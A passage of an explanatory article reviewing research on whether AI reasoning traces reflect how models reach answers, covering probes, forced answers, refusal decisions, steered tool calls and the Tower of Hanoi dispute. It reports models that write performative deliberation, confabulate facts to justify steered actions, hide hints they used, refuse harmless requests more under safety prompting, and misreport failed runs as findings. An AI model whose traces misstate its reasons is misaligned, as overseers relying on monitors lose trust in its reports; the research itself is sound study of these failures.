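Forcing an answer avoids that worry. The experimenter cuts the trace short, closes it and makes the model give its final answer at once. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early form of this test, which cuts the trace after each sentence. If the answer stops changing well before the end, the model had probably reached its conclusion before it wrote the remaining sentences. The method's weakness is that a sudden stop puts the model in a situation it rarely encounters. In two of the mid-sized models that Boppana and colleagues tested,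 forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, even though the models had more text to work from.

To test how much the text alone reveals, the researchers used a monitor, a second language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that reads the unfinished trace. They told it not to solve the question, only to name the option the trace was leading to, or to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. If the probe or a forced answer yields the final answer long before the monitor can name it, the trace is not showing readers an answer that can already be obtained from the model.

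### Recall questions and hard science questions

Boppana and colleagues applied all three methods to DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. They used 528 questions from a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly test recall, and 157 of the doctoral-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

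To measure the difference, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the trace and averaged the difference in slope between the monitor's curve and the curve for the probe or the forced answers. The average is near zero when both methods gain accuracy at the same rate, and large when the probe or the forced answers are accurate from the start while the monitor's accuracy is still rising.

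| Model | Questions | Gap, probe and monitor | Gap, forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1's traces were largely performative on recall questions, while on hard science questions the text and the internal answer developed together. But the gap only compares how fast the probe and the monitor improve, so it would also be zero if the monitor trailed the probe by the same distance throughout. On GPQA, the probe and the forced answers did stay somewhat ahead of the monitor.

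GPT-OSS's gap on GPQA was still about half its gap on MMLU, so even on hard questions its text lagged behind its answer. The probe may explain part of this, because the researchers trained it on MMLU and it predicted only 51% of GPT-OSS's GPQA answers, against 68% of DeepSeek-R1's. But the forced answers, which don't use the probe, show a similar gap. GPT-OSS's traces also have fewer steps, which makes the curves noisier. The safest reading is that difficulty reduces performative reasoning in both models and nearly removes it in DeepSeek-R1.

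Two of DeepSeek-R1's answers show the contrast. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted option B with over 90% confidence before the trace began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, and the probe's reading did not change. The other question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe at first favoured the answer that fits Python 2, with growing confidence. At step 38 the trace turned to the difference between the two versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

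### Changes of course

Boppana and colleagues also asked whether moments such as "wait" and "I just realized" are part of the performance. They had the monitor mark every step where the trace backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden insight. They then compared traces in which the probe was at least 90% confident at every step (215 of 522 on MMLU) with the rest. The monitor marked 2.0% of DeepSeek-R1's steps in the confident traces and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

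Changes of course are about twice as common when the model is internally less certain, so they carry some information about its certainty. But this is much weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, and a reader who sees "wait" in a trace can't conclude that the model was uncertain.

The timing was also unclear, and the researchers concluded that no simple rule connects written reconsiderations to jumps in the probe's confidence. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a jump as it did elsewhere, which could mean that the writing followed an internal change. This pattern did not hold on GPQA, and in GPT-OSS the reconsiderations tended to come before the jump. The results also depended on how many steps the researchers counted and how large a jump they required.

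### How much of the trace the answer needs

If the answer is present early, the model could stop writing at that point. Boppana and colleagues ended DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, which saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence saved half of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The GPQA result is surprising because the reasoning on that test appeared to be genuine. It suggests that the model often keeps writing long after it reaches its answer, even when it needs the trace to get there.

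In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of the final answer at the end of each step in several families of reasoning-trained models. The models usually moved between temporary guesses before this probability jumped to a high value and stayed there. The jump often happened within a single step and well before the end of the trace. Stopping at the jump shortened traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

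Steps that leave the answer unchanged can still be useful. Someone who adds up a column of figures twice and gets the same total has learned that the total is probably right. A recheck that finds no error will appear to have no effect in this kind of measurement, whether or not it could have found one. To learn whether it could, an experimenter has to put an error in the trace.

Performative reasoning depends on the model as well as the question. Boppana and colleagues also tested DeepSeek's smaller trace-trained models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On the same MMLU questions, the answer was readable earlier in the largest model than in the small ones, presumably because a large model knows more of the answers. The models' training also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

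The problem also occurs in models that are prompted to reason rather than trained to. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, using probes to predict the answer from the activations before the first step. Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On questions about anachronisms, every probe scored at least 0.988. Scores were between 0.69 and 0.88 on a logical deduction task, where written steps also improved accuracy most. Prompted and trained models thus show the same pattern, with the answer settled before the steps on questions that are easy for the model and emerging during them on harder ones.

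### Readable does not mean decided

A probe can find information that the model is not yet using. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared what probes could read during arithmetic problems with the answers the model gave when asked directly at different points in the trace. The direct answers changed a good deal, and usually became and stayed correct only near the end. The paper therefore warns against treating an early, confident probe result as proof that the model has committed to an answer. It recommends checking whether the model would give that answer, whether the answer stays the same through later steps, and what happens if an experimenter intervenes.

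A probe late in the trace may also be detecting what the model is about to write. If the next sentence will be "so the answer is B", the activations may contain "B" only because the model is about to write it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates this signal from one about the final answer. This is a weak objection to a probe that works before the trace begins, when the answer may be thousands of tokens away, and it does not apply to forced answers.

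Boppana and colleagues have fairly strong evidence for their claim, at least on recall questions, because their probe and their forced answers agree. Studies that rely on a probe alone support only a weaker claim.

### Refusing or complying with a request

Deciding whether to help with a request takes judgement, unlike exam questions, which have known answers. Many researchers expected thinking to improve this judgement by helping the model recognise disguised harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful requests, most worded to get past safety training, and 2,885 harmless requests of a kind models tend to refuse. Four classifiers voted on whether each final response was a refusal.

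Ri and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from the activations at the first token of the trace, whether the model would eventually refuse. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 and a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on refusals and on compliant responses) of 76–88%. The first word itself was nearly useless as a predictor, so the probe was not just detecting an opening such as "Sorry". When the researchers moved the probe back through the prompt, the signal was weak until close to the end, where it rose sharply.

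Even the best of these probes was wrong about one time in eight, which leaves room for the trace to change some outcomes. To see how much it did, the researchers sampled eight traces for each request and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length. From each shortened trace, they had the model write eight final responses. If q is the share of the eight that are refusals, the *continuation variance* is

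4q(1 − q)

Suppose seven of the eight responses refuse and one complies. Then q is 7/8, and the variance is 4 × 0.875 × 0.125, or about 0.44. An even split gives the maximum of 1, and a unanimous result gives 0. If a fair coin decided each response, the average would be 0.875, because eight tosses often come out uneven. The actual average was below 0.2 in every model after only 20% of the trace, and it fell further as the trace grew. The average would be 0.2 if a little under half of the shortened traces split seven to one and the rest were unanimous.

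Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the trace, and that later thinking mostly completes what the opening began. The variance alone doesn't prove this. If all eight responses refused at the 20% mark and all eight complied at the 60% mark, the variance would be zero at both points, even though the outcome had reversed. In most of the models, compliance did rise somewhat as the researchers kept more of the trace.

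The researchers close much of this gap by analysing single sentences. They sampled four traces for each of 500 requests and had three language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the traces contained at least one swing between refusal and compliance, such as a worry about misuse followed by a reason to help. For each swing, they cut the trace just before and just after it and sampled 100 final responses from each version.

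In about 74% of the swings on average (73–77% depending on the model), the outcome was already locked, meaning that at least 95 of the 100 responses before the swing fell on the same side. Between 71% and 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. A reader would have seen a model weighing both sides, when in most cases the outcome was already settled. The few swings that affected the outcome nearly always moved it in the direction the words indicated, so real deliberation does occur, though rarely.

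### Thinking and the balance of errors

A model can err by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Refusing more often reduces the first kind of error but increases the second, so better judgement should reduce both. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each request with thinking on and 32 with it off, and compared the majority verdicts. Thinking left the verdict unchanged for 70–97% of requests, and no model made fewer errors of both kinds. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning complied with more harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

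Qwen3-8B's verdicts might have changed so little because some reasoning still appears in its answers with thinking off. That doesn't easily explain why, when verdicts did change, the models became uniformly more lenient or more strict. Forcing the models to think past the point where they would normally stop made little further difference.

Ri and colleagues also tried methods that other researchers had designed to make models deliberate about safety. One of them, starting the trace with "Let's think about safety first", cut Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful requests from 71% to 31% but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 21% to 49%. Swings that affected the outcome fell from 0.19 to 0.03 per trace. A training method called ThinkSafe had similar results, lowering Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance from 87% to 31% and raising its needless refusals from 6% to 45%. Words about safety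 made the models more cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

All four models are open and small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial systems. Several other open models, including one with 32 billion parameters, showed the same early signal. The experiment also concerns a model's own decision to help, which is a different task from classifying someone else's text.

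### Choosing whether to use a tool

Many models can call tools, such as a weather service or a music player, and must decide when to do so. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied this choice in two small reasoning-trained models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used two collections of requests, When2Call and BFCL, which both include cases where no available tool fits. A probe on the activations just before the first token of the trace predicted whether the model would call a tool. Its AUROC was above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and collection, and above 0.95 in three. Its predictions matched those of a probe at the end of the trace more than 80% of the time.

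Between those two points, the choice became harder to read, and was hardest to read about 5% of the way into the trace. Ri and colleagues saw a similar dip for refusals. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that thinking introduces uncertainty, which the model then resolves. But both studies probed one token at a time, and Boppana and colleagues found that single-token probes can miss an answer that a probe with access to the whole trace detects. The dip may partly reflect where the model stores the choice while it writes about something else.

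Esakkiraja and colleagues then tested whether the early signal affects the choice. They averaged the activations before the trace for cases that ended in a tool call, subtracted the average for cases that did not, and used the difference as a steering direction. They added a large multiple of this direction to push the model towards a call, or subtracted it to push the model away, using 100 fresh examples each time. At the strongest setting, Qwen3-4B changed its choice in 26–62% of cases and GLM-Z1-9B in 11–79%. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task did not change any choices.

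One request was to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote in its trace that no function could play music, and told the user so. Under steering, it wrote the same in its trace, but then concluded that the right action must be to set the volume to 100, and did so. This was typical of the cases in which steering induced a tool call. Two model judges compared the traces before and after steering and agreed on 58 such cases for Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53, the steered trace contained invented facts or user intentions that supported the call. In the other five, the model acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it.

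This is the most direct evidence here that a trace can justify a choice that something else caused, but it has limits. The researchers applied the steering throughout the trace as well as before it, so the experiment does not isolate the moment before the first word. The steering was also far stronger than anything the model would encounter in normal use. Even so, it often failed to change the models' choices. On When2Call, GLM-Z1-9B kept its original choice in at least 79% of cases.

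Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with thinking on than with it off. On When2Call, the strongest steering towards a tool call changed 62% of its choices with thinking on and 29% with it off. The model could have used its trace to detect that something was wrong, but more often the trace justified the new choice.

### What happens when the steps change

None of this shows that written steps are useless. An easy case needs no steps, so its answer should be readable early. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* points out that reasoning written after the conclusion may still be a faithful account of it. Researchers have to change the steps to find out whether an answer depends on them.

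von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did this with nine open reasoning-trained models. They collected 600 mathematics problems that every model had solved, plus smaller sets in science and logic. They interrupted each model's own trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven edits. These included adding a wrong step, inserting a false mathematical fact and replacing a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued from the edited trace eight times.

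After nearly all the edits, most of the models still gave the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts on almost all problems. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well. In one trace about a two-digit number, the researchers inserted a passage on the American government's power to end slavery. The model wrote that the passage was about the Civil War while its problem was about a number, then continued solving the problem.

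Recovery could mean that the model checked the bad step, or that it already had its answer and ignored the trace. Other results from the same study suggest that the models did read the text. Expressions of doubt normally appear in about 15% of sentences. They became more frequent right after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. The edits also made the traces longer, which would be odd if the models were ignoring the text. Inserting Wikipedia text more than tripled the length of the traces on average.

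In the most telling edit, the researchers had another model reword the trace so far without changing any facts. This removed most of the expressions of doubt, leaving about 7% of sentences doubtful, and the share stayed low as the original model continued. Traces became shorter in most models, by about 60% in three of them, and this edit reduced accuracy more consistently than any other. The more confident style evidently led the models to check less.

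Some of the ability to recover comes from the model rather than the text. When the strong model QwQ-32B took over traces from the smallest model after 30% of their length, it reached the majority threshold on 97% of problems. When the smallest model took over QwQ-32B's traces, it reached the threshold on 67%, barely more than the 65% it reached with its own.

Models that were not trained to write long reasoning traces can depend much more on the written steps, and this can make their answers worse. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first part of a worked solution to a school mathematics problem and asked them to finish it. When one equation was wrong, such as 9 × 4 = 15, small models lost 50–60% of their accuracy, while large ones lost much less. Adding correct but redundant steps lowered accuracy by no more than 6%, even for the smallest models. The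 small models' answers clearly depended on the steps, but this was because the models copied the error forward.

If corrupting a step changes the answer, the model used that step and failed to check it. If the answer stays the same, the model may have checked the step carefully or ignored the text completely. Researchers can distinguish these cases by seeing whether the model then identifies the error, and whether it puts in more effort after a harmful edit than after a harmless one.

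Reasoning-trained models seem to be better at finding errors when that is the task. Von Recum and colleagues tested this on a benchmark where models must find the first wrong step in somebody else's reasoning. The fairest comparison is between the thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-30B.

| Type of reasoning | With thinking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 38.1% | 15.2% |
| Logical deduction | 76.8% | 57.2% |
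| Multistep arithmetic | 76.4% | 76.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| Sorting words | 50.8% | 2.8% |

Thinking helped greatly on three of the tasks and hardly at all on the other two. The version without thinking is a Qwen3 Instruct model, which may have nearly matched the thinking version on those two tasks by reasoning in its answers.

### Stated reasons in prompted and trained models

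A trace can affect the answer and still misstate the reasons for it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for this without planting hints or editing traces. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that compare two things in opposite orders, such as whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro and whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. They asked every model to think step by step and collected ten responses to each question.

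The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina. In a larger sample, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" 198 times out of 200 when asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, typically reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. It also answered "no" to the reversed question 126 times out of 200, often arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each trace is plausible alone, but together they suggest that the model leaned towards "no" before it produced the argument.

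Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors went in the same direction as the model's general bias on that type of question. The highest rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.5%, for GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary model used in commercial products. Two comparisons are relevant to what reasoning training adds to a step-by-step prompt. The rate was 1.23% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, and 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 1.84% with thinking off and 0.04%, or two pairs, with a small thinking budget.

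Models trained to reason therefore tend to contradict themselves less, but this training is neither necessary for a low contradiction rate nor a guarantee of one. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had no such training, matched DeepSeek-R1's rate of 0.37%. When the researchers raised Claude's thinking budget from 1,024 tokens to 64,000, its rate rose to 0.25%. Part of Claude's very low rate with the smaller budget came from not answering. It declined to answer at least once on 27% of questions with that budget, but on only 6.5% with the larger one, where it sometimes invented facts to support a yes or a no.

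Faulty recall may explain some of the contradictions. The order of a question may affect which facts the model recalls, and the trace may then faithfully show its reasoning from the wrong facts. Arcuschin and colleagues found inconsistent facts in most unfaithful pairs. In the median model, though, 18% of the pairs used the same facts and changed only the argument, which faulty recall cannot explain. The researchers also trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B's activations from before the trace. It accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how often the model said yes to different types of question. The model's tendency to say yes or no was therefore partly present before it wrote the first step, as with the refusals and the tool calls.

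The researchers found a different kind of false reasoning in answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult American mathematics contest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, was asked to find every whole number n for which a certain equation has solutions. It showed that n = 1 works, tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and then stated that "careful examination" ruled out every larger n. The answer was right, but the trace contained no such examination. In all three pairs of models they compared, the thinking version took fewer of these shortcuts in its correct answers.

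### Hints that models use but do not mention

The best-known way to test a model's stated reasons is to plant a cause and check whether the trace mentions it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic inserted hints about the answer into questions and examined cases where the model had evidently used the hint. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning-trained models mentioned the hint in only 25–39% of those cases. Boppana and colleagues note that, in the same experiment, reward training made the traces more faithful at first, but the improvement then levelled off. Rewarding a model for the right answer does not specifically encourage it to report where the answer came from.

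Those models are now old, and later work suggests the rate can change. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a method that trains models to acknowledge such influences. It cut the share of cases where the influence went undetected from 88% to 6%. This shows that a model can learn to disclose a cue, at least of the kind it was trained on.

The hint experiment and the contradiction rates of well under 1% measure different things. Arcuschin and colleagues counted how often a bias that nobody had planted was strong enough to make a model contradict itself. The hint experiment started with cases where a misleading or improper cue had already influenced the model's answer, and tested whether the written steps revealed this to a reader. In security work, an attacker may supply the cue, such as a comment that calls a piece of code safe. A model that seldom contradicts itself on ordinary questions could still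 follow that comment and give a different reason for its verdict.

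## Does the analysis hold up as problems get harder?

A model can often answer an easy question before its trace begins, so the written steps matter most on hard problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning-trained models puzzles of increasing size and reported that the steps eventually stopped working altogether, with accuracy falling to zero. Critics replied the same month that the experiment was flawed. Both sides were partly right, and models have since done things that neither side's evidence would have predicted.

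### Puzzles of adjustable difficulty

Shojaee and colleagues wanted an alternative to mathematics contest problems because models may have seen them in training. Models scored lower on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while human contestants scored higher, which suggests that some of the older problems had leaked into the training data. The researchers used puzzles instead, so they could raise the difficulty gradually and have a program check every move.

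The study used four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap ends of a row. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

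The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and between DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. Each model tried each size of puzzle 25 times and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

On small puzzles, the models without trained reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models were more accurate. On large ones, both kinds scored zero, though the reasoning models' accuracy reached zero at a larger puzzle size. The reasoning models' traces grew longer with the size of the puzzle until accuracy was about to collapse, then became shorter, although the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. OpenAI's o3-mini showed this shortening most clearly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet less so.

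Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method for two of the puzzles into the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers suggested that current models might be reaching a fundamental barrier to general reasoning.

### The length of a Tower of Hanoi solution

To move n discs, a player moves the top n − 1 discs to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1 discs on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

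M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1

Each extra disc roughly doubles the work. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, estimated that a model needs about 10 tokens to write down one move. That gives these lengths for the final list alone:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
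| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The list of moves for 15 discs is about five times longer than the models could write, so a score of zero at that size isn't evidence of how well they reason. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped every case above 12 discs.

But the collapse began at seven or eight discs, where the list takes up at most 4% of the allowance. With eight discs, the first wrong move came near move 40. In an early draft of the reply, Lawsen calculated that the list would fit the allowance only up to six or seven discs, which would have explained the collapse. Readers pointed out that this calculation wrongly assumed that models rewrite the whole list after every move. In the corrected version, Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapses well before the list fills the allowance, and argues instead that models choose to stop. One model wrote,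 "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

Some models evidently did stop on purpose. Stopping early would leave a short list of correct moves, so it doesn't explain an error near move 40.

A rough estimate suggests that the models made more errors per move as the number of discs rose, rather than erring at a constant rate over more moves. If a model gets each move right with the same probability p, it gets k moves in a row right with probability p^k. A first error around move 40 implies that p is about 0.975. At that rate, a model would complete the 31 moves for five discs only 46% of the time (0.975^31), yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five discs almost every time. Claude's errors were also erratic. It got through more than 100 moves with 10 discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

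Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused some of DeepSeek-R1's errors by making the model always pick its most probable next token. It did no better, and on the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi it failed every time, whereas with random sampling it had solved the puzzle in 18.2% of attempts.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. The program is a textbook exercise, so the models may have recalled it. Still, the result fits Apple's finding that supplying the method did not help. The models seem to have been able to produce the method but failed to carry it out move by move.

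Whether that is a failure of reasoning depends on what the model is for. Shojaee and colleagues argue that letting a model run a program would reveal nothing about its own ability to follow logical steps. That's fair for the experiment, but an engineer who needed 32,767 moves would write the program. The same distinction matters in code review. A model that can run the code doesn't have to follow a loop through hundreds of repetitions in its trace, which is the kind of work the models failed at here.

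### River crossings with no solution

Apple's River Crossing test mistakenly included puzzles that cannot be solved. The boat held three people in all the larger puzzles, and a three-person boat cannot get six or more pairs of actors and agents across. The scoring program gave every answer to these puzzles a zero, even a correct statement that the puzzle was impossible. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They maintain that the finding stands, because most of the models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

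*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable river crossings and running each case 10 times. Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. This takes 197 crossings, but they repeat one simple pattern in which two pairs row over and one pair rows back. Gemini failed most often, and wrote the most, with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is evidently a poor measure of difficulty.

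Gemini also rarely failed on puzzles with two-seat boats, which Apple had used for the three-pair puzzle. So the point at which performance collapses depends on the model, or perhaps on whether it has memorised the solution, since the three-pair crossing is a very old puzzle with many published solutions.

The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. To rule out output length as the cause, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. Its success rate still fell sharply at around eight discs. This is the best evidence that Apple had found a real weakness, although the method adds a difficulty, because the model must work out what to do next from a half-finished position. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the full list of moves,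 and none of their answers reached the limit, so a lack of space can't explain their errors either.

Once the faults are removed, models no longer collapse on River Crossing beyond five pairs, but the mid-2025 models still collapse on the Tower of Hanoi.

### Research problems in late 2026

Those models are now long out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that a new Anthropic model produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Andrew Wiles had already proved that theorem in the 1990s, but OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra has also helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

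An OpenAI system also produced a proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. The written version is 1,147 pages long. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that by 12 November, physicists chosen by OpenAI had affirmed the computer-checked version, but the company had not yet released the written one.

In physics, *TheoPhysEval* (2026), by Chandra and colleagues, tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations with definite answers. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average of under $3 each.

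Models had trouble with eight discs in 2025, but later systems can keep much longer and harder arguments in order. This is strong evidence against a fundamental barrier, though it doesn't show how well current models would write out the 255 moves by hand.

### What a checked proof establishes

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a computer check each step against a small set of logical rules and reject the proof if any step is invalid. The steps of an accepted proof are therefore valid and lead to the conclusion, which a reader can't assume of an ordinary reasoning trace. A model can guess the verdict "vulnerable" and give bad reasons for it, but in formal mathematics a correct guess doesn't count without a valid proof.

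Passing the checker is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but weaker evidence that the model reasoned carefully. The checker tests only the formal statement, so people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. It also doesn't check the model's reasoning trace, which may contain thousands of pages of false starts and mistaken claims before the valid proof.

With a checker, a model can succeed at proofs even if most of its attempts are careless. If 1% of its attempts are valid, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of including at least one valid proof, and the checker will find it. If somebody asks the same model for a judgement that no program can check, and the model is just as careless, that person gets one attempt, which is probably bad, and has no quick way to tell.

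The physics results are less conclusive about the reasoning steps because the score depends on final answers. But luck is unlikely to explain 49 correct research calculations, and so is memory, since nobody had published the solutions. Graders also marked several correct answers wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. A model that was only reproducing familiar-looking results would probably not have got those answers right.

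### Work that no program can grade

The research group Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks once, without human help. The tasks included designing charts, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background as a new employee would get.

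*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would hand a task over to a model that met all of them. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. They could propose promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

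GPT-6 Astra made its worst mistake in this round when it ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Lawsen attributed a similar mistake to Apple. Astra had solved 49 of the 50 physics calculations. Checking why so many runs returned no answer takes far less skill, but the task didn't require that check.

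*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that six newer models still did not meet the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with whatever they tried first and had trouble recognising which results mattered. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve a draft by reviewing it. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points on these tasks, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks.

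These tasks come from one organisation with its own house style and standards, and a new employee would normally get some feedback before the final version. But Epoch's results fit a wider pattern. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones.

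The way companies train these models is a likely cause. Reward training of the kind DeepSeek published needs a program that can check whether an answer is right, so models get the most practice on problems that a program can check. It is harder to reward a model for noticing that an experiment is badly set up.

Still, models can do poorly even on tasks with a clear score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the agents had not seen. The agents could measure their progress and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

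Mantell and Stewart give another example, the strategy video game Slay the Spire, where anyone can see whether a run was won. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the highest, where the best human players win about 85%. Six months earlier, leading models had struggled to win at all. So performance still drops as a task gets harder, even when the result is easy to check, but the difficulty at which it drops is rising quickly.

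### Long, cluttered and contradictory input

Longer or messier input can also make problems harder. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested these effects separately on 16 open-weight models, some of them trained to reason. Every prompt gave a set of rules and one fact, and the model had to answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate". The prompts used random, meaningless names instead of real things, so the models couldn't rely on knowledge of the world.

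In the first part, the rules formed a chain of 1 to 128 steps: if A then B, if B then C, and so on. The second part mixed a four-step chain with up to 128 irrelevant rules. In the third, one premise contradicted the chain, for example by stating that C is false when the rules implied that C is true. Islam and colleagues counted "Indeterminate" as the right answer in these cases. They left out answers that hit a length limit, which avoids the problem with Apple's largest puzzles.

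Most models stayed close to perfect even with 128 steps, and irrelevant rules lowered the scores of only some of them. Contradictions lowered scores far more. On problems with contradictions, the ordinary models scored almost zero, including those with 24 and 27 billion parameters. The reasoning-trained models did better but were still unreliable.

The good results are hard to interpret because the correct answer to every question in the first two parts was "True". A model that always answered "True" would score 100% on both parts and zero on the third, and the ordinary models came very close to this pattern. Their scores therefore can't show that they followed 128 steps. The reasoning-trained models' partial success with contradictions is more informative, since they can't have given the same answer every time.

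The "True" answers counted as failures are defensible, because the prompt didn't specify how to handle conflicting premises, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. But before drawing any conclusion, a code reviewer should notice if the code doesn't perform the length check described in the comment above it.

### Effort in the wrong place

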